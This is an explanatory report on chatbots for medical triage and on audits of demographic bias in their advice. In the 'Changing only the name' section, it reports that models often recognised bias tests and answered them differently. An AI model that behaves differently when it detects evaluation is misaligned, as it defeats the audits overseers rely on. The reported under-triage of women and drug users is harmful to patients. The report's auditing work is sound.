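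AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, without extra medical training, and its developers designed it to ask questions before giving advice. During the conversation, it kept a private record of possible diagnoses and missing information, which it used to choose its questions. It then summarised the information it had gathered and invited corrections before presenting possible diagnoses to discuss with a clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

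This arrangement addresses both losses in the Oxford trial. The software draws out the missing details, and a professional receives the list of possible diagnoses, so the patient does not have to judge it alone. The study therefore cannot show whether the software helps people make better decisions by themselves. The patients had also already decided to seek care, and clinic staff had established that none of them needed an emergency department.

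The team also excluded people with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint, those whose main language was not English, and anyone who had only a phone. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits in the period. Of the 140 patients who agreed to take part, 114 started a conversation, 100 finished it and 98 then attended the appointment. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

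A physician watched every conversation live by video, out of the patient's sight, and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, if AMIE distressed the patient or if the patient asked. No conversation had to be stopped. That is reassuring, but with about 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be as high as 3%, even among patients the clinic had already screened.

In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors spoke to patients on three occasions. One physician checked for a possible emergency and found none. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. The published version includes more cases. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, clinical information was added in five conversations and the chatbot made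 something up in another. A doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious.

The clarification about emergency care is the most relevant of these to triage. Safety-netting protects patients whose condition worsens before an appointment. A user at home would have had no physician to notice that AMIE's safety-netting advice was unclear.

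AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of 98 cases (56%). The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 73 cases (75%) and its first seven in 88 (90%). Three internists established the final diagnosis from each patient's records eight weeks later. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed it, so the final diagnosis often depended on the judgement of a clinician who might have read AMIE's list before the visit. This could have made AMIE look somewhat more accurate than it was. AMIE was still accurate, though slightly less so, in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

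Reviewers who did not know where each plan came from rated AMIE's management plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians'. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. Neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's plans, so the plans did not affect anyone's care. Halfway through the study, the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because the replies had become slow, so the results combine two systems.

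Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, and that Google's parent company paid for the study. The study had no comparison group, and clinicians might well have valued a paper questionnaire too. Hits Radio quotes the researchers as writing that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told the station that a study with constant supervision cannot show how safe the chatbot would be without it.

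### What people do after the advice

Few studies have observed what people do after consulting a chatbot, which determines whether it improves their decisions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that the evidence on self-triage with chatbots rested largely on people's intentions. In the experiments it covers, people were less willing to follow advice from a chatbot than from a physician. Some scepticism is healthy when a chatbot understates how urgent a case is, but it would also make people less likely to follow correct advice to go to hospital.

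*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* has a much larger sample than the trials. It analyses all 116,890 assessments that users completed on the public website Symptomate between January and August 2025. Users could choose a structured questionnaire or a conversation with a language model, and both led to one of five triage recommendations. The website recorded what users said they intended to do next, but not what they did. Because users chose the format themselves, any difference between the two groups could reflect differences in the users or their symptoms.

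According to Xi's (2026) summary for the website 2 Minute Medicine, Cotte and colleagues compared patients' intentions and actual care after they used an AI platform to assess their symptoms. Patients were less uncertain afterwards and used healthcare more appropriately.

This is the most favourable evidence on real decisions, but it may not be about chatbots. Companies use the term "AI" for several kinds of symptom checker, including Symptomate's structured questionnaire, so the label does not show that Cotte and colleagues tested a language model. A change after using a tool also does not prove that the tool caused it, because some people become less uncertain once a day has passed and their symptoms have eased or become worse. Until the type of tool is clear, the study supports the older idea that a structured assessment can steer people towards suitable care, and we cannot weigh it against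 the Oxford result.

*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot used at a later stage, with 2,138 people at two centres in China. The chatbot, PreA, interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report for the doctor, including suggested diagnoses and tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA without help from staff and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. The patients who used PreA also rated ease of communication higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

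Shorter consultations saved doctors time, but patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot first, so their total time rose. The control group's doctors received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so some of the benefit might come from having any medical history at all, which a form could supply. The people in this trial were already waiting for a specialist, so PreA did not help them decide whether to seek care.

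### Using a chatbot over days and weeks

Trials present people with a single decision, but interviews suggest that patients often turn to chatbots before it is clear that they have a decision to make. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that people used chatbots for symptoms that were worrying but not clearly serious, typically a mild fever or skin irritation that would not go away, or something sudden at night when they were alone. One participant described such symptoms as "not serious enough to go to the hospital...but uncomfortable if left untreated". Long waits, distance and difficulty taking time off work also contributed.

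Without a chatbot, people in this position might wait until morning rather than carefully search the NHS website. A chatbot that does no better than a web search could still help someone who would otherwise have done nothing. It could also harm someone who would otherwise have phoned a nurse, by persuading them to wait. The Oxford trial cannot distinguish these effects, because everyone in the control group was told to look for help.

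Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients with various conditions for four weeks. The patients kept diaries of their chatbot use and then gave interviews. They used chatbots to weigh and negotiate decisions with their clinicians, prepare for appointments, make sense of medical terms and find emotional support. One patient with a perforated eardrum used a chatbot at several stages of care, in a different role each time.

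A group of 25 is too small to show how common any of this is. The participants also already used chatbots for their health, and the researchers had told them at the start that the tools do not replace professional care, which may have made them more cautious than most users. But the diaries show that people often get further advice after the first response. If a person returns to the chatbot two days later with a higher fever, it has another chance to recommend urgent care. But if it keeps to its earlier assessment that the illness is minor, it may reassure the person a second time.

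## When is different advice for different patients unfair?

Fair triage advice can differ between patients when there is a medical reason. If a 25-year-old woman and a 25-year-old man both report sudden pain low in the abdomen, the woman may have an ectopic pregnancy, so an assistant should ask her different questions and may rightly send her to hospital sooner. If the two report the same asthma symptoms and the assistant sends only the man to hospital, the difference is unfair because it has no medical reason.

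A workable definition of fair advice is that patients with the same medical need should get equally urgent advice. A difference between patients should change the advice only if it changes their medical risk or how they can reach care.

### Differences that medicine justifies

Telephone nurses allow for many such differences. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2026), a manual for US triage nurses, covers 268 adult protocols, 56 of them on women's health, and has separate protocols for infants. When a pregnant caller has hurt her back in a fall, the nurse starts with the pregnancy protocol, adds the back injury protocol if necessary, and gives the more urgent of the two recommendations. According to the guide, nurses may also need to know a caller's sex assigned at birth, for instance when the complaint is abdominal pain. A transgender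 man with this symptom could be pregnant.

Race alone seldom justifies different advice. Sickle cell disease is much more common in people of African descent, but most Black patients do not have it, so asking patients whether they have the disease is more informative than knowing their race.

Tests of language models often miss this distinction. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. They propose scoring models separately on whether they recognise differences that matter and whether they treat groups differently only when such a difference exists. An assistant that never considered pregnancy would do badly on the first score, and one that took men's asthma more seriously than women's would do badly on the second.

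*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often have information about the relevant differences but default to the simpler rule of treating everyone alike. Ten models did better when the researchers had them first identify the differences that matter in the situation, then decide as a separate step.

Simply telling a model to be fair could therefore make triage worse. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, Young and Matthews (2026) told models not to let patient demographics influence their clinical judgement. A model that took this literally would ignore age, which matters a great deal when someone has chest pain.

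### No insurance, no car, no hospital nearby

Money, transport and distance affect what a person can do about an illness, but not how ill they are. These cases become easier if the assistant assesses how soon the patient needs care separately from where and how they can get it.

| The patient's situation | How soon they need care | Where and how they can get it |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | No change | Suggest affordable services that can treat the problem |
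| No car | No change, or sooner if transport will take hours | Suggest an ambulance for an emergency, or a phone or video consultation for a minor problem |
| Nearest hospital two hours away | Often sooner | Plan the journey before the condition gets worse |

Someone who lives ten minutes from a hospital can wait to see whether a pain gets worse, but someone two hours away may not be able to. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content allows nurses to recommend more urgent care when a patient lives far away or has a complex medical history, and generally discourages them from recommending less urgent care.

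Insurance is the hardest of the three. An unnecessary emergency visit can leave an uninsured person with a large bill, so over-triage harms them more than it harms someone with good insurance. This is a reasonable argument for telling them about cheaper options, but a weak one for lowering the stated urgency. An assistant that lowered it without explanation would be deciding for the patient how much risk to take to save money, and would routinely give poorer people less cautious advice. It should state the same urgency as it would for an insured patient and let the patient weigh the cost. US law requires most hospital emergency departments to examine people whether or not they can pay.

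Tests also need to separate these kinds of change. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored only urgency, so they could not tell from the scores whether ChatGPT Health had suggested a cheaper clinic to patients without insurance.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) varies patient details such as insurance, housing, language, health literacy and substance use, and counts shifts towards more and less urgent care separately. More urgent advice for a homeless patient with an infected wound may be good care, because they will struggle to keep it clean, but less urgent advice would be hard to defend. Substance use is harder to judge, because withdrawal can be dangerous but a history of drug use also attracts prejudice.

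### Counterfactual pairs and the re-run floor

Researchers usually look for unfair differences by comparing counterfactual pairs, two versions of one case that differ only in a patient characteristic such as sex or race. Young and Matthews made 9,346 pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department. They switched the patient's gender and replaced the first name with one typical of the other gender and the same race, but kept the age, symptoms, vital signs and medicines.

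They left out 22 cases, such as those involving the prostate or ovaries, because switching the patient's sex would have made no sense. They kept cases of ordinary abdominal pain, so the more urgent advice given to the woman may have been medically justified in some cases. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) handles this problem better by having its raters judge whether the ideal answers to the two versions should differ.

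Three simple measures describe the results:

- **Flip rate** = pairs in which the two answers differ ÷ all pairs
- **Re-run floor** = repeat runs of an identical prompt in which the two answers differ ÷ all such repeats
- **Direction ratio** = flips that give the woman less urgent advice ÷ flips that give the man less urgent advice

The floor is necessary because a chatbot can change its answer when nothing about the patient has changed. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 written cases ten times each through an AI agent that made six yes-or-no clinical decisions per case. Two runs of the same case disagreed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate ranged from 2.2% for escalation to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. The answer never changed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the disagreement came from the other 21.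 Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the models' size and maker did not predict it.

An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for each system, in the settings that patients will use. Making the software always pick the most probable word lowers the floor, but it also changes what the auditor is testing. A small change that lowers the probability of "go to hospital" from 51% to 49% could then change the answer every time.

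A flip rate close to the floor does not prove that an assistant is fair. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

expected flip rate = average re-run floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

Suppose an assistant sends a man with certain symptoms to hospital 50% of the time and a woman with the same symptoms 40% of the time. Repeat runs for the same patient disagree 50% of the time for the man and 48% for the woman, which gives an average, or floor, of 49%. The answers for the man and the woman disagree 50% of the time. This flip rate is only one percentage point above the floor, although the assistant sends ten fewer women than men to hospital for every hundred of each.

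### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 pairs, each with a woman and a man, and records only whether the assistant sends each patient to the emergency department. The answers differ in 120 pairs, a flip rate of 12%. The woman gets the less urgent advice in 82 of them and the man in 38, a direction ratio of 2.2. When the researcher reruns both versions unchanged, 40 answers in 1,000 flip, a floor of 4%.

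The flip rate is three times the floor, so the patient's stated gender did affect the answers. The effect worked against women overall, as the assistant sent 44 fewer women than men to hospital per 1,000 pairs. If gender made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 82 to 38 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests (McNemar's test).

Unlike the ratio, the formula can indicate whether gender affected all cases equally. If gender had lowered every woman's chance of being sent to hospital by the same 4.4 percentage points, it would have added only about two flips to the floor (0.044² × 1,000), but it added 80. Gender therefore seems to have made a large difference in a minority of cases, and in some of those the man got the less urgent advice. The researcher should look for the types of complaint in which this happened.

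The results leave several things open:

- **Which flips gender caused.** About 40 of the 120 would have happened anyway, and a single run of each version cannot identify them. The researcher would have to run both versions of each case many times.
- **Which answer was right.** If the man did not need hospital, the woman got the better advice. Only a reference answer can settle whether the assistant under-triaged her or over-triaged him.
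- **What the assistant reacted to.** If the pairs also differ in first name, the name may have caused some of the flips.
- **How many real patients this would affect.** The mix of cases in a test seldom matches real use, and many users never state their gender.

An even split of 60 to 60 would not have shown that the assistant was fair either. It might under-triage women with chest pain and men with depression, and the two errors would cancel out in the total.

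A study that finds no difference has to report how large a difference it could have missed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) calculates this as 2.8 × the standard deviation of the paired differences ÷ the square root of the number of pairs, which is the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time. It also uses equivalence tests, which check whether the plausible differences all fall within a margin set in advance. In its first experiment, differences in pain ratings were within one point on a ten-point scale. The experiment also detected no difference in decisions about opioids, but it did not show that there was none, because the data could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

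### Comparing whole groups

Counterfactual pairs show whether an assistant treats the same patient differently. They do not show whether it works equally well for everyone who uses it, because groups differ in their illnesses and in how they describe them. Two further measures compare groups of different patients:

- **Under-triage gap** = under-triage rate in one group − under-triage rate in the other. For emergencies, the under-triage rate is the number that the assistant failed to send to hospital divided by all emergencies in the group.
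- **Calibration gap** = the difference between two groups in how often patients given the same advice turn out to need it. Young and Matthews calculate the share of women and of men at each ESI level who were admitted to hospital, and take the largest difference.

An assistant is well calibrated across groups if people who get the same advice are equally likely to be seriously ill, whichever group they belong to. If it only decides whether to send someone to hospital, the share of people sent who have an emergency must be the same in each group.

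An assistant can pass one fairness test and fail another. In *EQUITRIAGE*, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 had a direction ratio of 2.15 against women, but its calibration gap was only 0.013, well within the researchers' limit of 0.03. Calibration also depends on the outcome researchers choose. If they choose hospital admission, the result reflects decisions by clinicians, who may themselves treat men and women differently.

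### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups use the same tool. Group A has 100 emergencies and group B has 200, perhaps because group B's members are older.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 100 | 200 |
| Emergencies the tool sends to hospital | 80 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| People sent needlessly | 80 | 160 |
| Share of those sent who have an emergency | 50% | 50% |
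| People without an emergency | 900 | 800 |
| Share of these people sent needlessly | 8.9% | 20% |

The tool catches the same share of emergencies in both groups, and in each group, half of the people it sends to emergency care have an emergency. It looks fair by both measures, but someone in group B who has no emergency is more than twice as likely to make a needless trip as someone without one in group A.

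This follows from the arithmetic, whatever the tool's design. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the rates are always related in this way:

needless referral rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − V) ÷ V × share of emergencies caught

Here p is the share of the group that has an emergency, and V is the share of those sent who have one. This gives 0.1 ÷ 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 8.9% for group A and 0.2 ÷ 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 20% for group B. If p differs between the groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the tool makes no needless referrals.

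The table below shows what the tool would have to do in group B to match group A on any two of the three measures.

| Measures that match group A | Emergencies caught in group B | Share of those sent who have an emergency | People sent needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught and share of those sent who have one | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Emergencies caught and needless trips | 80% | 69% | 8.9% |
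| Share of those sent who have an emergency and needless trips | 36% | 50% | 8.9% |

The last row would be dangerous, as the tool would miss 129 of the 200 emergencies in group B. The middle row looks best, but a designer could achieve it only by making the tool better at recognising who in group B does not have an emergency, which requires more information or a better model.

Chouldechova derived the result during a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were correct, which was possible because 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

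*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reached a similar result for scores with many levels. According to *Fairness Metrics* (2020), the conflict disappears only if the groups have the same rate of the outcome or the predictions are perfect.

### What the designer has to choose

The designer has to decide which error should be equal across groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while calibration matters most for a score that a physician interprets. An assistant that advises people at home is closer to the screening test, because a clinician will examine anyone it sends to hospital but not those it tells to stay at home. Equal rates of under-triage should therefore come first. However, groups with more emergencies will then also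 make more needless trips, a serious burden if those groups are also poorer.

A designer could equalise the error rates by using a different threshold for each group. But two people with identical symptoms might then get different advice because of their group, which is unfair under a counterfactual test. A lower threshold for older people is defensible because age changes the risk, but a different threshold by race would be much harder to justify.

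Equal error rates across groups are also not enough. A tool that missed half of the emergencies in every group would have no under-triage gap. And if the clinicians who set the reference answers tend to take some patients less seriously, a tool that copies them will score well. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit, because its rules for acceptable care come from the same health system whose disparities they want to detect.

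Better information makes the choice easier. Suppose the tool in the example caught 95% of emergencies, and nine in ten of the people it sent to emergency care needed to go. It would then needlessly send 1.2% of the people without an emergency in group A and 2.6% in group B. Group B's rate would still be more than twice group A's, but the gap would shrink from 11 percentage points to about 1.5. An assistant that asks the right questions before advising can therefore be fairer as well as safer.

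## Does the advice change when the patient's race, sex or income is stated?

The advice changed in several large tests, most clearly when the patient's sex, income or housing was stated. The evidence on race is weaker, and in two audits run in autumn 2026, stating it had almost no effect. Nearly all the tests had the model act as hospital staff, so the results apply only loosely to people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms.

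### Nine models and 32 versions of each patient

The largest test, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, April 2025), gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. It presented each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and asked about triage priority, diagnostic tests, treatment and mental health assessment. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers, or about six for each combination of model, case and background.

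The advice sometimes changed even when the clinical details stayed the same. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models more often recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income ones. Some models also escalated care based on the patient's demographics, particularly by recommending a mental health evaluation. Patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ received escalated advice more often than the same patients without a label.

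The escalation is mostly over-triage, which can still do harm. If a patient with chest pain mentions a same-sex partner, a needless psychiatric assessment could distract clinicians from a possible heart problem. The income gap in scans is the hardest difference to justify medically. It could mean too few scans for poorer patients, too many for richer ones, or both.

With 1.7 million answers, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so the size of each difference matters more than its significance. The models in the study are now old, but the same group later repeated the test with GPT-5 and found no improvement.

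### Sex in emergency triage

Young and Matthews focused on sex in *EQUITRIAGE*, published in May 2026. They gave five models 18,714 vignettes, nearly all in pairs that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Each model assigned an ESI level under four prompts, which produced 374,275 completed evaluations.

The table shows the main results. A direction ratio above 1 means that the woman received the less urgent level more often than the man. Agreement is measured by weighted kappa, which compares the model's levels with those hospital staff assigned. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

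| Model | Flip rate | Direction ratio | Flip rate with name, age and sex hidden | Agreement with staff | Agreement with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.458 | 0.268 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 0.598 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 0.535 | 0.359 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.366 |
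| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.436 | −0.017 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash under-triaged women relative to men. In every 1,000 pairs, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in about 82 and the man in about 38. For Gemini, the figures were about 67 and 50. Nemotron slightly under-triaged men relative to women, and the small differences for the other two models could be due to chance.

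The bias was much stronger for chest pain, so a hospital that checked only the overall ratio would underestimate it. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.8 to 1. The error is most dangerous for women with chest pain, and emergency departments already have a record of under-triaging women with heart attacks.

Gemini's bias also grew with the patient's age. Its ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. In human care, by contrast, the best-documented gap in deaths after a heart attack affects younger women. Young and Matthews suggest that the models may attribute an older woman's symptoms to something harmless, such as anxiety or muscle pain, more readily than an older man's, but they did not test this.

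The size of the bias against women also varied by race. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.79 for Hispanic patients, 2.47 for Asian patients and 1.92 for Black patients. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) also found differences between combinations of sex and race in emergency triage. In the same study, language models handled missing data better than conventional machine learning did, so the older software is not obviously safer.

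### How much of the flipping was noise

Young and Matthews concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender, because every flip rate exceeded 5%, the limit they had set in advance for random variation. But they measured random variation in only one model, Gemini, which changed its answer in 2 of 499 repeats (0.4%).

The column with hidden identities is a rough check on the others. With the name, age and sex removed and the pronouns made neutral, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining flips would be the model giving different answers to the same text. If so, DeepSeek and Mistral flipped about as often when nothing differed as when the gender did, and Nemotron flipped more often when nothing differed. Removing the age may make some cases harder to triage and the answers less consistent, but the comparison suggests that most of the flips in these three models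 had nothing to do with gender.

Random flips would not lean so far in one direction, so they do not explain DeepSeek's bias against women. The audit is therefore good evidence that two of the five models under-triaged women, but much weaker evidence that gender affected all five.

### Hiding identity, fairness instructions and step-by-step reasoning

One of three remedies Young and Matthews tested was hiding the patient's name, age and sex. This cut Gemini's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, while its agreement with staff fell only from 0.598 to 0.584. Part of the drop in flip rate is automatic, since a stable model must give the same answer to two identical texts. Agreement fell more for other models, from 0.535 to 0.446 for DeepSeek and from 0.436 to 0.208 for Nemotron, possibly because age matters in triage.

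Hiding a patient's identity may also fail outside a test, because a list of medicines or the wording of a complaint can reveal a good deal about the patient. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such indirect cues in emergency records, each in a positive and a negative form. Young and Matthews cite the results as evidence that bias can persist after explicit identifiers are removed. In a chatbot for patients, hiding sex would also remove information needed to assess possible pregnancy.

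The second remedy was an instruction to judge only clinical severity and not let demographics influence the decision. It lowered Gemini's direction ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing agreement, but barely changed DeepSeek's, which went from 2.15 to 2.12. The flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews read this as greater sensitivity to gender. There is no re-run floor for that prompt, so the rise could equally mean that the longer instruction made the models less stable.

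The last remedy was to have the model reason step by step through the complaint, the vital signs and the likely resource needs before choosing a level. Agreement with staff fell in all five models, by 0.13 to 0.59. Gemini, the most accurate model under the ordinary prompt, put 93% of patients at level 1, the level for people who need immediate resuscitation. Young and Matthews think listing risk factors one by one led the models to treat each as a reason for more urgency. A result this extreme might also come partly from how the software extracted the final level from a longer answer.

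None of the five was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem before answering. The finding is a reason to test "think step by step" before adding it to a triage prompt, but it may not hold for current reasoning models.

### Children's triage with one fact added

*EQUITRIAGE* swapped one gender for another. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (October 2026) instead added one fact, such as "uninsured", to cases that gave only clinical details. It tested ten open models on 352 real cases from children's emergency triage, with and without the added fact. The prompt told the models to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and similar facts.

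The researchers left one model out of the bias analysis because it gave the same triage level on all five repeat runs in only 3.7% of cases. Among the others, the share of answers that changed after an added line ranged from 5.3% to 41.2%. Models that were larger or trained on medical text were not reliably more consistent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer 40.8% of the time, and Google's medical model MedGemma-27B-IT had the highest rate, at 41.2%.

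Of the models tested, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed its answers least often. The researchers had trained it further on triage cases with levels assigned by nurses. Without this training, the model changed 16.0% of its answers. The table shows how some of the added lines affected the version without the extra training.

| Line added to the case | Became less urgent | Became more urgent |
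|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| No substance use | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Active substance use disorder | 19.9% | 6.5% |

Adding the word "White" changed about 16% of the answers, so some of the changes come from adding any line at all. Comparing opposite descriptions of the patient is therefore more useful. The two race rows differ by only about six cases in 352. Income and housing made a large difference in favour of the poorer child, who received more urgent advice. Needing an interpreter also pushed answers towards more urgent care.

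Mentioning substance use had the opposite effect, nearly doubling the share of cases in which the advice became less urgent, from 10.8% to 19.9%. This shift is more worrying, because the clinical details were unchanged and a patient with a history of drug use can be just as ill as anyone else.

Further training reduced most of these effects, and the trained model still moved to a more urgent level every time the researchers added that the child was having a seizure. However, telling it that the patient had arrived during a busy night or weekend still made its answer less urgent in 10.5% of cases, even though this has no bearing on how ill the child is.

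The researchers repeated the audit on 245 cases written in the style of the ESI handbook, and the trained model was again among the steadiest. They describe this as an external check, but they had also trained the model on 245 handbook-style cases. If these are the same cases, the check is weak evidence of how the model would handle new patients. A steady model could still be unfair, because one trained on nurses' decisions could repeat any bias in them without ever reacting to an added line.

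### Almost no difference in pain management

In November 2026, Young and Matthews published a second audit with a very different result. Clinicians have often undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients, so a model that had learned this pattern from medical text would be expected to rate their pain lower or recommend weaker drugs. The audit's first experiment tested four small models and detected no such difference, but its results for opioids were very uncertain.

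The second, much larger experiment covered 17 models. The researchers ran some of them with different settings, such as reasoning switched on or off, for a total of 24 configurations. All 24 configurations answered the six cases from the first experiment, and 17 of them also answered 50 cases written by a clinician. Each patient appeared under eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, which the text either stated or implied through a name.

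None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, some would look significant by chance. In the 50 clinician-written cases, the largest difference in the pain rating was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. Six differences remained significant under a looser correction within a single model, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered an opioid more often. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to white men. Because opioids carry risks, offering them more often is not necessarily better care.

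The choice of model mattered far more. When the patient was a white man, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often on a commercial service than on the researchers' own computer. The two versions differed in numerical precision, software and prompt format, so the cause is unclear. A hospital that audits one installation of a model may therefore not be able to rely on the results for another.

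The opioid results are even less conclusive than the pain ratings. Nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of the white men in the clinician-written cases, so they could hardly have offered one more often to any other group. The correct answer in every one of those cases was a low dose, so the test could not show whether a model wrongly gives opioids to some groups and rightly refuses others.

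In an early trial run, some cases included the patient's own pain score. Two of the four models repeated that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. The researchers removed the scores because a copied number cannot reveal bias. But people who consult a chatbot may well say "my pain is 9 out of 10", and a model that accepts the number treats everyone who says it alike. It could still pass on differences in how people describe pain.

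### Changing only the name

The other audit that found almost no effect used names alone. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They fixed their main test in advance, which prevented them from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards, but that test concerned hiring, and triage was a secondary part of the study.

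The triage test used 12 emergency cases, each presented under 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two sexes. The models rated each patient's priority from 1 to 5, decided whether to escalate the patient to urgent care, and ranked patients in groups of four. Across the three fields, none of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

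The triage ratings are the strongest part of this result. Patients with Black names scored 0.003 points higher than those with white names, and the test could have detected a difference as small as 0.026 points. The rankings were much less sensitive and could not reliably detect a gap below 0.23 of a place, so a small penalty remains possible. When the researchers planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to check the method, they measured a gap of half a place as 0.48 but could not distinguish a gap of a tenth of a place from zero.

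Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models could often tell when they were being tested. When four copies of one case appeared side by side with different names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They responded the same way when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race specifically. The researchers therefore relied on groups in which the patients also had different illnesses. In those groups, the models seldom identified the request as a test, and being listed first improved a patient's rank by about 0.11 of a place.

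### Homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history

A further audit in *npj Digital Medicine* (Jarrett and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in emergency priority with what had happened to the patients. According to Young and Matthews' summary, models changed patients' priority in harmful ways in response to psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use, but not in response to race, language or insurance.

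Unlike most of the others, this design can use patients' outcomes to check independently whether a change in advice was for the worse. Its findings also fit the children's audit, where substance use made a model's advice less urgent and race had little effect.

The list includes facts that clinicians legitimately want to know, such as drug use and homelessness. A triage system cannot just delete this information, but it must not let a note about drug use make chest pain seem less serious. Young and Matthews cite another audit in which stigmatising language in a patient's notes led models to recommend less aggressive care, and the effect grew with the amount of such language. The tone in which clinicians record such facts may therefore be part of the cause.

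### Why the audits disagree

Random variation in the models' answers explains some of the disagreement. In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity altered an answer only about half a percentage point more often than re-running the prompt did (median across models and settings). *EQUITRIAGE* reported flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8%, but much of that was probably inconsistency between runs. The results of the two audits by Young and Matthews are closer than their headline figures suggest, although random variation cannot explain DeepSeek's lopsided ratio.

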